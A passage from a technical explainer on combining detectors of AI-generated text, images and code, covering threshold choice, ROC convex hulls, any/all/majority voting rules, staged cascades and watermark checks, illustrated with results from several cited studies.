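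Epoch AI used each product's default verdict, so its test doesn't show what a different threshold would achieve, except through its treatment of "mixed" verdicts. It counted a "mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss. Counting it as a flag would have reduced Pangram's misses on the imitations from 10% to 6% without adding any false positives, because no human passage received that verdict. On the admissions essays, the same change multiplied Pangram's false positives, so whether a looser threshold is worthwhile depends on the kind of human writing being checked.

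Two larger tests used Pangram's newest versions. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text became common, and it flagged two. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on English documents from public benchmarks. It caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google language model given a simple prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, and the team left out human documents whose origin it doubted.

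| Test | Version of Pangram | Human items flagged | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | May 2025 | 0 of 1,992 | 0.19% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0.74% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 0.04% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 0.04% |

The Epoch AI sample is too small to confirm the 0.5% cap, especially because its five passages from each author are not fully independent. The two largest samples support a cap well below 0.1% on the kinds of text they cover, but they cannot rank the best detectors by false-positive rate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, because Pangram and Gemini differed by only one document.

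### What a new threshold cannot do

Moving the threshold selects a different point on the detector's ROC curve but doesn't change the curve. If human and AI items receive the same scores, no threshold can separate them, so catching more of the AI items means flagging more of the human ones.

Sometimes a detector gives so few intermediate scores that even a large change in the threshold can leave almost all verdicts the same, so the curve has few distinct points to choose from. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that Pangram gave most human texts a score of 0 and most AI texts a score of 1. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent original abstracts it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%.

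Scores that bunch near 0 and 1 can still differ by small amounts, and the useful thresholds are then close to 0 or 1. In the study by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram missed 2.2% of the Claude Opus 4 passages at a threshold of 0.5. Under the 0.5% cap, which required a threshold below 0.1, it missed about 0.4%. On restaurant reviews, the gap between recall and false-positive rate was widest at a threshold of 0.002. A user who tried only thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 would wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters.

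Moving the threshold cannot separate passages that have exactly the same score. GPTZero flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the 0.5% cap it flagged nothing, so its recall dropped from 97% to zero with no usable operating point in between. This suggests that the 14 or so human passages it had flagged shared the top score with the AI passages.

### Choosing at random between two detectors

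A website can fill such a gap without better scores by acting on only a random share of flags. If it acts on each GPTZero flag with a probability of 70%, the false-positive rate falls from 0.71% to 0.5%, which meets the cap, and recall on the Claude Opus 4 passages falls from 97% to 68%. Meeting the cap with the threshold alone caught none of the AI text.

The same trick works with any two detectors, or with two thresholds of one detector. Let detector A have a false-positive rate fA and a recall rA, and detector B have fB and rB. For each item, a random draw independent of its content sends it to B with probability w and otherwise to A. The mixture then has

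false-positive rate = (1 − w) fA + w fB
recall = (1 − w) rA + w rB

As w goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line from A to B on the ROC plot. Anyone with both detectors can reach every point on the line, even if the two have learned the same thing.

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes a method for choosing classifiers. The method plots the operating points of every available detector, along with the points for flagging nothing and flagging everything. The ROC convex hull is the line a string would make if stretched over the top of these points. A detector below the hull is never the best choice, whatever the prevalence and however much weight each kind of error gets, because some detector or mixture of detectors on the hull has higher recall at the same false-positive rate.

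A single detector's ROC curve can fall below its own convex hull. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.70 on the Mistral texts, and it caught 49% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Choosing at random, for each text, between applying that 1% threshold and flagging the text regardless produces a straight line as the odds vary, with an area of 0.74 under it. At some false-positive rates, this random choice would therefore have caught more AI texts than Fast-DetectGPT's own threshold.

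The hull also shows which operating point to use when someone can put a price on the errors. With prevalence p, the average cost per item is p × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × cost of a false flag. Points of equal cost form straight lines with the slope

slope = (1 − p) / p × cost of a false flag / cost of a miss

Expected harm is lowest at the point where a line of this slope touches the hull from above. If 10% of texts are AI-generated and a false flag is ten times as bad as a miss, the slope is 90. The hull rises from the origin to GPTZero's operating point with a slope of 137, which is the likelihood ratio of its flag. Because 137 is greater than 90, using GPTZero does less expected harm than flagging nothing. At a prevalence of 1%, the line's slope becomes 990, and a user with only GPTZero would do better to flag nothing.

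A lottery is unsuitable for deciding misconduct cases because two identical essays could receive opposite verdicts, but it is a useful baseline for evaluating ensembles.

### A fair test for an ensemble

An ensemble passes a fair test if it has higher recall than its best member when that member's threshold is set to give the same false-positive rate. Comparing the ensemble with members at their default thresholds can show an improvement that isn't real. For example, an ensemble that includes Originality.ai might catch 80% of the Claude Opus 4 passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. This would look like a gain of 17 points over Originality.ai's 63% at its default threshold. But Originality.ai alone catches 86% with its false-positive rate capped at 1%, so the ensemble would be 6 points worse.

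The ensemble and the single detector should be compared on items that weren't used to tune them, because an ensemble has more settings and can overfit a sample more than a single threshold can. The comparison also needs enough human-made items to establish that the two false-positive rates match. At a rate of 1%, 300 human-made items would produce three false positives on average, so getting two from one system and four from the other is little evidence that their rates differ.

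When the members have different strengths, the hull is harder for an ensemble to beat. Suppose detector A catches 60% of AI text at a false-positive rate of 1%, detector B catches 90% at 5%, and neither has a better setting in between. Tossing a coin to choose which detector to use on each text would catch 75% at a false-positive rate of 3%. An ensemble of the two that catches 72% at the same rate would therefore be worse than choosing at random, even though its results fall between those of A and B.

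## Requiring one, several or all detectors to agree

The simplest ensembles combine verdicts rather than scores, so they also work with detectors that only output yes or no. An "any" rule flags an item if at least one detector flags it, and an "all" rule flags it only if every detector does. An "at least k of n" rule allows thresholds between these two by flagging an item if k or more of the n detectors flag it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) calls this the most general voting rule, with majority voting as a special case. Doctors combine diagnostic tests in the same way. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the "any" rule "believe the positive" and the "all" rule "believe the negative".

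### What the rules do to independent detectors

Suppose the detectors are conditionally independent: among AI items alone, and among human items alone, knowing one detector's errors doesn't help to predict another's. Detector 1 has recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁, detector 2 has r₂ and f₂, and so on up to n. An "any" rule misses an AI item only if every detector misses it, and the chance of that is the product of their miss rates. The same reasoning applies to human items:

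recall of "any" = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)
false-positive rate of "any" = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

An "all" rule needs every detector to flag the item, so the rates multiply directly:

recall of "all" = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
false-positive rate of "all" = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

For "at least k of n", add up the chances of exactly k flags, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. If every detector has the same recall r, this gives

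recall of "at least k of n" = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

and replacing r with f gives the false-positive rate. For two out of three detectors with different recalls, the formula is

recall of "at least two of three" = r₁r₂ + r₁r₃ + r₂r₃ − 2r₁r₂r₃

Each of the first three terms includes the case where all three detectors flag the item, so their sum counts that case three times. The last term subtracts two of those counts. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas for medical tests.

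Take three independent detectors that each have a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 5.9% | 15% |
| At least two | 89.6% | 0.12% | 88% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0008% | 99.8% |

The "any" rule raises both recall and the false alarm rate, and the "all" rule lowers both. The "at least two" rule improves both rates here, but only because each detector catches more than half of the AI items. If all three detectors have the same recall r, going from one detector to two out of three changes recall by r(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is negative when r is below one half. For example, three detectors with a recall of 40% each would catch only 35% of the AI items under this rule.

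Real detectors are rarely independent, but some of these results hold anyway. An "any" rule flags everything that each member flags, so its recall and false-positive rate are at least as high as any member's. An "all" rule can't have a higher recall or false-positive rate than any member. For two tests, *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives an upper limit of f₁ + f₂ on the false-positive rate of "any" and a lower limit of r₁ + r₂ − 1 on the recall of "all".

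The first limit extends to any number of detectors and gives a safe way to set their thresholds. An "any" rule with five detectors stays within a cap of 1% if each detector flags at most 0.2% of human work. Nakajima and Mizuno used an "any" rule to screen scientific abstracts, with each of their own detectors set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Ten independent detectors at that setting would flag 9.6% of human abstracts under an "any" rule.

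### Three classifiers on 4,000 images

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested these rules for judging images in legal proceedings, where a false accusation can do more harm than a miss. The paper cites Scots law, which requires evidence from a second independent source for the crucial facts of a criminal case. The test set contained 2,000 images attributed to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, posted on X in April 2026, and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014.

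Ali ran three open classifiers on all 4,000 images. Classifier A is a version of the vision model SigLIP2 trained further on 120,000 images, half of them AI-generated. Classifier B combines SigLIP2 with another vision model, DINOv2, and was trained on about 95,000 images. The third comes from *Community Forensics* (2024), which trained it on 2.7 million generated images and as many real ones. All three predate GPT-Image-2.

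| Detector | AI images flagged (of 2,000) | Photographs flagged (of 2,000) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1,701 | 336 | 85.0% | 16.8% | 83.5% |
| Classifier B | 1,582 | 110 | 79.1% | 5.5% | 93.5% |
| Community Forensics | 150 | 1 | 7.5% | 0.05% | 99.3% |

The next table compares the results of each rule with what the formulas predict from these rates.

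| Rule | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged | Recall (predicted) | False-positive rate (predicted) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 1,914 | 414 | 95.7% (97.1%) | 20.7% (21.4%) | 82.2% |
| At least two | 1,389 | 33 | 69.5% (69.5%) | 1.7% (0.9%) | 97.7% |
| All three | 130 | 0 | 6.5% (5.0%) | 0% (under 0.001%) | 100% |

Assuming that the classifiers miss images independently, the formula predicts recall to within 1.5 percentage points for every rule. However, all three classifiers missed 86 of the AI images, while the formula predicts 58, so their misses coincided somewhat more often than they would by chance.

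At least two classifiers wrongly flagged 33 of the photographs, when about 19 would be expected if the classifiers were independent. Random variation would rarely produce so large an excess. Joint false alarms are so rare that 14 more of them nearly double the false-positive rate. A few extra agreements on AI images barely change recall, since the two main classifiers already agree on well over a thousand. At 1% prevalence, requiring at least two classifiers to agree would give a precision of 43% if they were independent, but the measured rates give 30%.

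The choice of images limits how far these rates generalize. *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild* (Zewde, Ren et al., 2026) explains that the dataset Ali cites for the AI images identifies them mainly through users who said they had used the model and through X's "Made with AI" badge. A third of its images are posters, infographics and other text graphics, and an unknown share are edited photographs. Old Flickr photographs are almost certainly free of generative AI, but they differ from these images in subject as well as origin. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the classifiers would flag a poster that a person designed in 2026.

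### Comparing "at least two" with its members

At the same false-positive rate, the "at least two" rule catches far more AI images than a random choice between individual detectors at their default thresholds. The rule caught 69.5% of the AI images at a false-positive rate of 1.65%. Choosing at random between Community Forensics and classifier B, with odds set to give the same false-positive rate, would catch about 28%.

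One of the ensemble's own detectors, set to a new threshold, would be a stronger baseline. To match the ensemble on its own, classifier B would need a stricter threshold that cut its false alarms from 110 to 33 while lowering its recall by no more than ten points. Ali left this comparison to future work, so these results don't settle whether requiring at least two detectors to agree works better than adjusting one detector's threshold.

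In practice, the "at least two of three" rule required A and B to agree, because Community Forensics flagged so few images that its vote almost never decided the outcome. The rule flagged 1,389 AI images and 33 photographs. A and B had both flagged at least 1,369 of those AI images and at least 32 of the photographs.

### One bad threshold in an "all" rule

Community Forensics caught only 7.5% of the AI images because its threshold was far too high for this content. Ali's plot of its scores shows that the AI images and the photographs separate, but at a very low score. Most GPT-Image-2 images scored higher than the photographs but still fell below the threshold. The classifier had evidently learned something from training on nearly 5,000 generators that carried over to GPT-Image-2, though most of this didn't show in its verdicts.

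An "all" rule can't catch more than its least sensitive member, so this threshold limited the ensemble's recall to at most 7.5%, however well A and B performed. The rule flagged 130 of the 150 AI images that Community Forensics had flagged, losing 20 to remove one false alarm. Classifier A and Community Forensics had the least similar sets of catches of any pair of classifiers, but that didn't make them good partners under this rule, because requiring both to agree caught only 132 AI images.

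Suppose, for illustration, that a lower threshold gave Community Forensics a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. By the formulas, "all three" would then catch 47% of the AI images and flag about 0.05% of the photographs. The tester should therefore set each member's threshold using relevant human work before choosing a rule. Otherwise, a member that rarely flags anything will block nearly every flag under "all" and contribute almost nothing under "at least two".

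### Adding a strong detector and a watermark check

Ali also ran Hive's commercial detector and OpenAI's public checker, which looks for the SynthID watermark. Both services limited the number of queries, so Ali used a subset of 200 AI images and 200 photographs. Hive's detector identified GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 images it flagged, which suggests that it was trained on images from that model.

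| Detector | AI images flagged (of 200) | Photographs flagged (of 200) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 169 | 38 | 84.5% | 19.0% |
| Classifier B | 159 | 22 | 79.5% | 11.0% |
| Community Forensics | 19 | 0 | 9.5% | 0% |
| Hive | 168 | 0 | 84.0% | 0% |
| SynthID | 36 | 0 | 18.0% | 0% |

Classifier B's false-positive rate was twice as high on this subset as on the full set of 4,000, a larger gap than a random draw of 200 photographs would normally produce. The subset is best for comparing detectors and rules on the same images, and its rates shouldn't be compared with those from the full set.

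| Rule, all five detectors | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 196 | 56 | 98.0% | 28.0% | 77.8% |
| At least two | 183 | 4 | 91.5% | 2.0% | 97.9% |
| At least three | 138 | 0 | 69.0% | 0% | 100% |
| At least four | 34 | 0 | 17.0% | 0% | 100% |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | – |

Someone who wants no false alarms would do better with Hive alone than with a rule that at least three detectors must agree. Neither flagged any of the 200 photographs, but Hive caught 84% of the AI images and the ensemble caught 69%. With so few photographs, the actual false-positive rate of either could still be as high as 1.8%.

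The "at least two" rule is easier to justify. It caught 18 AI images that Hive had missed, but it lost three that only Hive had caught and raised four false alarms. Ali points out that its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, was 94.8%, against 92.0% for Hive. That advantage depends on half the test images being AI. At the measured error rates, Hive alone would make fewer mistakes if less than about 21% of the images were AI. Hive might also catch more than 84% of AI images if its threshold were loose enough to allow four false alarms.

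Counting flags equally underuses Hive. It flagged no photographs, so there was little reason to require a second detector to confirm its flags. A rule that flags an image if Hive does, or if at least two detectors do, would have caught 186 AI images with the same four false alarms. That is only three more images, and choosing a rule after seeing the results tends to make it look better than it is. But Böttcher and colleagues reach a rule of the same form from the published error rates of three COVID-19 tests. They found that accepting a positive from the most specific test alone, or from the other two together, is one of the most efficient of the 256 possible ways to turn three yes-or-no results into one verdict, if the tests are independent. The image rule is a simple case of weighted voting, in which Hive gets two votes, every other detector gets one, and two votes are needed to flag an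 image.

### What the SynthID result shows

SynthID's 18% recall mostly reflects the dates of the posts. The checker found no watermark in the 145 AI images posted from 21 to 24 April, but found one in 36 of the 55 posted from 25 to 28 April. OpenAI announced the watermark on 19 May, but Ali concludes from these results that the company had begun adding it almost a month earlier.

Several things could explain why the checker found no watermark in 19 of the later images. Users may have made them before 25 April, the rollout may have been gradual, X's processing may have damaged the signal, or some posts may have credited the wrong model. The 65% detection rate after 25 April is therefore a poor estimate of how often the checker recognises a watermarked image.

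Adding SynthID as a fifth vote to the four classifiers raised the number of AI images caught from 178 to 183 under the "at least two" rule and from 127 to 138 under "at least three", with no extra false alarms. The "at least one" count stayed at 196 because each watermarked image already had a flag from at least one classifier. An "all" rule would do much worse with SynthID included, since it would miss every AI image from a generator that doesn't use the watermark.

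### One noisy member in an "any" rule

A detector that flags too much undermines an "any" rule, just as Community Forensics undermined the "all" rule. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined five scores from three image detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 generated faces. One of their rules takes the highest of the five scores. With a threshold of 0.5, this is an "any" rule, because it flags an image whenever at least one score is above 0.5.

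The ensemble, which flagged a face if any of its detectors did, had an accuracy of 71.9%, while the best single detector reached 94.7%. One member, Nonescape, caught 98.8% of the generated faces but also flagged 396 of the 1,000 real ones, so the ensemble flagged those too. The ensemble made 563 errors in total. At most 12 of these were misses, because Nonescape missed only 12 generated faces, so the ensemble falsely flagged at least 551 real faces.

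A majority vote of the five scores did better, with 85.5% accuracy, but still did worse than the best single detector. Three of the five caught 54% or fewer of the generated faces at a threshold of 0.5, which probably lowered the majority vote's recall. Two of those three separated photographs from generated faces much better at thresholds below 0.2. The photographs and generated faces also differed in JPEG compression, so the detectors may have relied partly on that difference, and the exact accuracies may not carry over to other images.

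Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the "any" rule on a much wider range of detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench*. Their benchmark has 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs. They ran ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in forensics and eight general-purpose multimodal models, which answered "real" or "fake". They then paired each detector with every detector from the other two groups.

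| Pair | Median gain in recall | Median rise in false-positive rate | Pairs with better balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual + general-purpose | 9.4 points | 9.0 points | 35 of 80 |
| Specialist + general-purpose | 11.8 points | 11.5 points | 24 of 48 |
| Visual + specialist | 14.7 points | 7.7 points | 44 of 60 |

The changes are relative to the general-purpose model in the pair, or to the specialist if the pair has no general-purpose model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of photographs cleared, so it improves only if recall rises by more than the false-positive rate. That happened in 103 of the 188 pairs (55%).

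In the pairs with a general-purpose model, flags that only the second detector raised were weak evidence because, going by the medians, they were about as common on genuine photographs as on AI images. The general-purpose models' own flags were on average about nine times as common on AI images as on photographs. Adding more detectors doesn't solve this problem. An "any" rule over all 24 detectors would miss only eight of the 600 AI images, but it would falsely flag at least 316 of the 638 photographs, because the specialist FakeVLM flags that many by itself.

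The "any" rule works much better when both detectors rarely flag genuine photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, caught 360 AI images and flagged 10 photographs. B-Free, a visual detector, flagged 20 photographs and caught 79 of the AI images that Gemini had missed. Together they catch 73% of the AI images, up from 60% for Gemini alone. The false-positive rate rises from 1.6% to at most 4.7%, which would happen if none of their false alarms overlapped. Gemini gives only yes-or-no answers and so has no threshold to lower, which makes adding a second detector one of the few ways to raise its recall.

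## Cascades that decide in stages

Under an "any" rule, the first flag settles the verdict, so running the remaining detectors is wasted work. A cascade is an ensemble that avoids this by running its detectors in stages and passing on only the cases that earlier stages haven't settled.

### Three designs

An early-accept cascade starts with a detector set to a very high threshold. The cascade flags every item that scores above this threshold, and a second detector decides the rest. This is an "any" rule, because an item is flagged if either detector flags it.

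In an early-reject cascade, the first detector uses a low threshold. It clears every item that scores below it and sends the rest to the second detector. The cascade flags an item only if both detectors flag it, so this is an "all" rule.

In the third design, the first detector has two thresholds. The cascade flags items that score above the upper threshold, clears those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person or to a detector that takes more resources to run. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this "believe the extreme", because the first test decides only the clear-cut cases.

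Call the first detector's recall r₁. Where it has two thresholds, call its recall r_high at the upper one and r_low at the lower one. Let r₂ be the second stage's recall on the AI items that reach it. Then

recall of early accept = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂
recall of early reject = r₁ × r₂
recall with two thresholds = r_high + (r_low − r_high) × r₂

Replacing each recall with the matching false-positive rate gives the cascade's false-positive rate. These formulas hold even if the detectors make related errors, because r₂ is measured only on the items that reach the second stage. If the detectors are conditionally independent, r₂ is the second detector's ordinary recall, and the first two formulas become those for "any" and "all".

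Swapping the order of the two detectors in an early-accept or early-reject cascade doesn't change any verdict, as long as each detector keeps its threshold. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) make the same point about medical tests, where the order changes only the expected cost of testing.

They also show how to stage a majority vote of three tests by running the third only when the first two disagree. If three independent detectors each had a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the first two would disagree on about 7% of items at 10% prevalence. The third detector could skip the other 93% without changing any verdict.

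### What staging saves

If the first detector costs c₁ per item and the second costs c₂, the average cost per item is

cost = c₁ + (share of items passed on) × c₂

An early-accept cascade passes on the items that the first detector doesn't flag, and an early-reject cascade passes on those that it does. With prevalence p and a first-stage false-positive rate of f₁, the shares are

passed on by early accept = p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)(1 − f₁)
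passed on by early reject = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × f₁

Visokay and colleagues measured the speeds of detectors on archived web pages. Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars 10.6. At these speeds, one million pages would take open Pangram 9.2 hours and Binoculars 26.2 hours.

The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose open Pangram, the first stage, has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% at its upper threshold, and a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20% at its lower one. Suppose also that Binoculars has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, that the two detectors are conditionally independent, and that 24% of the pages are AI-generated.

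| Design | Pages passed on | Total time | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars alone | – | 26.2 hours | 80% | 2.0% |
| Early accept | 88% | 32.3 hours | 90% | 2.1% |
| Early reject | 38% | 19.2 hours | 76% | 0.4% |
| Two thresholds | 26% | 16.0 hours | 86% | 0.5% |

All three cascades take less time than running both detectors on every page, which would take 35.4 hours. But the early-accept cascade takes longer than Binoculars alone, because its first stage takes 9.2 hours and cuts Binoculars' running time by only about 3 hours.

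A first stage saves computing time only if it settles a larger share of the items than c₁ / c₂, the ratio of its computing time per item to the second stage's. That ratio is 35% here. The early-reject stage exceeds it, settling 62% of the pages, but the early-accept stage settles only 12%.

An early-accept stage saves even less when AI content is rare, because it mostly settles AI items. At 1% prevalence, it would settle 0.6% of the pages in this example, while the early-reject stage would settle 79%. An early-accept stage is then worth adding only for the AI items that the second detector would miss.

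If the second stage is much slower, the first stage can save time by settling a smaller share of the texts. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing text detectors, measured 427 milliseconds per text for RAiDAr, one of the more accurate detectors in its comparison. At that speed, a million texts would take almost five days. If open Pangram were the first stage and ran at its measured speed on the same machine, it would need to settle only about 8% of the texts to save time.

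When either detector could go first, the cost formula implies that it should be the one with the lower cost divided by the share of items it would settle in first place. In the early-reject example, that is open Pangram, which takes 33 milliseconds per page and settles 62% of pages, or 54 milliseconds per page settled. Binoculars would settle 79% of pages, but at 119 milliseconds each.

Besides computing time, Böttcher and Felder include the harm a medical test can do, such as the risks of an invasive procedure. A university whose second stage is an interview could likewise count the burden on honest students, and would then want the first stage to clear as many of them as possible.

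### Early rejection in face detection

The early-reject cascade goes back to *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which used it to find faces in photographs. The program examined every position in an image at several sizes, for a total of 75 million small windows in a test set of 130 images. Those images contained only 507 faces, so almost all the work was ruling windows out.

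Each stage scored a window using simple features, such as whether the eye region was darker than the cheeks. Viola and Jones showed that two such features were enough for a useful first stage. This stage, with its threshold lowered, kept every face in a validation set and passed on 40% of the windows without faces. The full cascade had 38 stages and 6,061 features but evaluated only about ten features per window on average. It ran roughly 15 times faster than a leading earlier system by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade.

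Viola and Jones credit Rowley and colleagues with a similar idea, in which a fast, less accurate network found candidate regions for a slower one. Viola and Jones's 2001 design extended this to a long chain in which no single stage has to be precise. Suppose each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and wrongly passes 30% of the windows without faces. Together, the stages keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and wrongly pass 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the windows without faces.

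The same multiplication makes misses accumulate. If each stage kept 90% of the faces, ten stages would keep 35%. A later stage cannot recover a face that an earlier one has discarded, so lowering the last stage's threshold to its minimum has the same effect as removing that stage. Any further gain in recall requires lowering an earlier stage's threshold.

In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones recommend cascades for problems in which positives are very rare. Screening for AI content can be one of these. A journal that expects few AI-written submissions can first use a detector that takes little compute to clear most submissions, provided that it sets that detector's threshold low enough to miss almost no AI text.

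A two-stage cascade also works when the first stage isn't a trained classifier. Ali describes earlier work by Pikies and Ali at the internet company Cloudflare, in which a neural network had to confirm each match found by traditional algorithms for comparing strings of text. This removed some correct matches but a disproportionate number of false ones, as an "all" rule should if the second stage adds information.

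### A threshold for each stage

A plain "any" or "all" rule can also use a different threshold for each detector, though testers often leave them all at 0.5. In a cascade, each stage has a different task, so a shared threshold rarely makes sense. An early-accept stage needs a very low false-positive rate because no later stage can reverse its flags. An early-reject stage needs very high recall, but many false positives are acceptable because the next stage will check them.

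The second stage needs a threshold set on the items that reach it, which are usually harder than average. Viola and Jones found that later stages had higher false-positive rates at any given recall, because the earlier stages had already removed the easy image windows.

Ali's image test shows the same effect. If classifier A had acted as an early-reject stage for classifier B, 336 of the 2,000 photographs would have reached B. Classifier B flagged 5.5% of all the photographs but almost 10% of those 336.

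To set the thresholds of an early-accept cascade with a 1% cap on false positives, a tester could start with 10,000 human texts and set the first threshold so that ten of them, or 0.1%, score above it. The other 9,990 go to the second detector, whose threshold can be set to flag up to 90 more. This caps only the observed rate at 1%, so the tester should use the stricter binomial counts to be confident that the true rate stays below 1%.

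An early-reject cascade needs about as many human texts for testing as a single detector does to support the same overall cap on false positives. If the first stage passes 20% of human texts to the second, the second stage can flag 0.5% of those and still meet an overall cap of 0.1%. Supporting a 0.5% cap with 95% confidence takes only 598 human texts, but all of them must have reached the second stage, so the tester needs about 2,990 to begin with. A single detector needs 2,995 for a 0.1% cap.

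*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a more systematic approach, in which testers use each test's performance on the cases that reach it to search for a set of thresholds that meets a target for the whole sequence. To measure this performance for two detectors, a tester should run both on every item in the tuning sample, even though the cascade will later skip many of those runs. Running the second detector only on items passed on by the first gives a biased estimate of its general performance.

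### A watermark check as the first stage

A watermark check is a natural early-accept stage because the SynthID check flagged no photographs in Ali's test. Images with no detected watermark go on to the next detector, since a missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image is real. The watermark check adds few or no false positives, so the next detector can use nearly all of the number allowed for the whole cascade.

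Suppose that 30% of AI images carry a readable watermark and no human-made image does. The images without one go to a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The cascade's recall is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%, and its false-positive rate remains 2%. A user satisfied with 80% recall overall could tighten the detector's threshold until it caught only about 71% of the unmarked AI images, which would reduce false alarms.

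The check is easy to automate. In a July 2026 update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that other organisations' software could use it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service returns separate results for an image's C2PA record and its SynthID watermark, each either "detected" or "not_detected". A C2PA result can also include the issuer, the model and the time of generation, which gives a reviewer more specific information than a score.

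When a stage returns "not_detected", the cascade should run the next stage. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of image detectors, notes that only detectors that judge the content itself can help with unmarked content. How much the first stage helps therefore depends on how many AI items carry a mark it can read.

What a watermark shows can also differ slightly from what the user wants to know. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's image watermark, distinguishes between establishing where content came from and detecting AI-generated content in general. OpenAI says that its tool looks for signs that OpenAI's products processed a file. Such a file could be a photograph that someone took with a camera and then edited with ChatGPT. A newspaper that bans only fully generated images should send such a file to an editor rather than flag it automatically.

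C2PA metadata could also support early rejection, since it can include a signature made at the moment of capture. A newspaper that trusts a particular camera's signature could clear images with an intact capture record and run detectors on the rest. Most human-made images have no such record, so its absence would not be a reason for suspicion.

### Leaving the middle to a person

The two-threshold design suits cases where a person makes the difficult decisions. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested a version of it on peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. Its detector gives each review three probabilities, for AI-generated, human-written, and human-written but refined by a language model. By default, it chooses the most probable label, even if the probabilities are 0.51 for AI-generated and 0.48 for human-written.

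The detector gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.91 when the label was correct and 0.72 when it was wrong. The researchers therefore accepted a label only if its probability was at least 0.80 and set the other reviews aside for a person to judge. They accepted the detector's labels for 79% of the reviews, and 94.7% of these labels were correct. At these rates, in a batch of 1,000 reviews, they would accept 790 labels, about 42 of them wrong, and leave 210 reviews for a person.

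The higher bar also sharply reduced the detector's main error, labeling human reviews as refined by a language model. But the accuracy figure covers all three labels, so it doesn't show how many accusations were false. It also covers only the reviews that the detector settled, and doesn't measure how well people would judge the other 21%. The detector's low confidence suggests that many of those are hard cases.

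*Sem-Detect* requires the same confidence for every label. A conference that considers a false accusation worse than a miss could require 0.95 for "AI-generated" and keep 0.80 for "human-written". More reviews would then go to a person, and fewer reviewers would be accused automatically.

### A cascade for computer code

For *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) needed a detector to estimate how much of the code on GitHub came from AI. They tried seven existing detectors, all designed for ordinary text, and found that each did well on precision or recall but not both. They built a cascade to fix this imbalance.

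Wang and colleagues used 79,672 code files in ten programming languages, half written by humans and half by AI. The human files came from 172 open-source projects and dated from 2008 to 2010. Eleven language models wrote the AI files as solutions to 165 programming tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on 30% of the files, dropped the two weakest, and built the cascade from the other five. They then tested the cascade on the remaining 70%.

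The first stage uses only HCR, the member with the highest precision. If HCR's score for a file is above 0.9, the cascade flags the file and stops. Otherwise, the second stage takes a weighted average of all five scores, in which HCR counts twice and the others, named Y-En3, DAD, Y-Zh2 and ORD, count once:

final score = (2 × HCR + Y-En3 + DAD + Y-Zh2 + ORD) / 6

The cascade labels the file human if the final score is below 0.53 and AI-generated otherwise. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.53.

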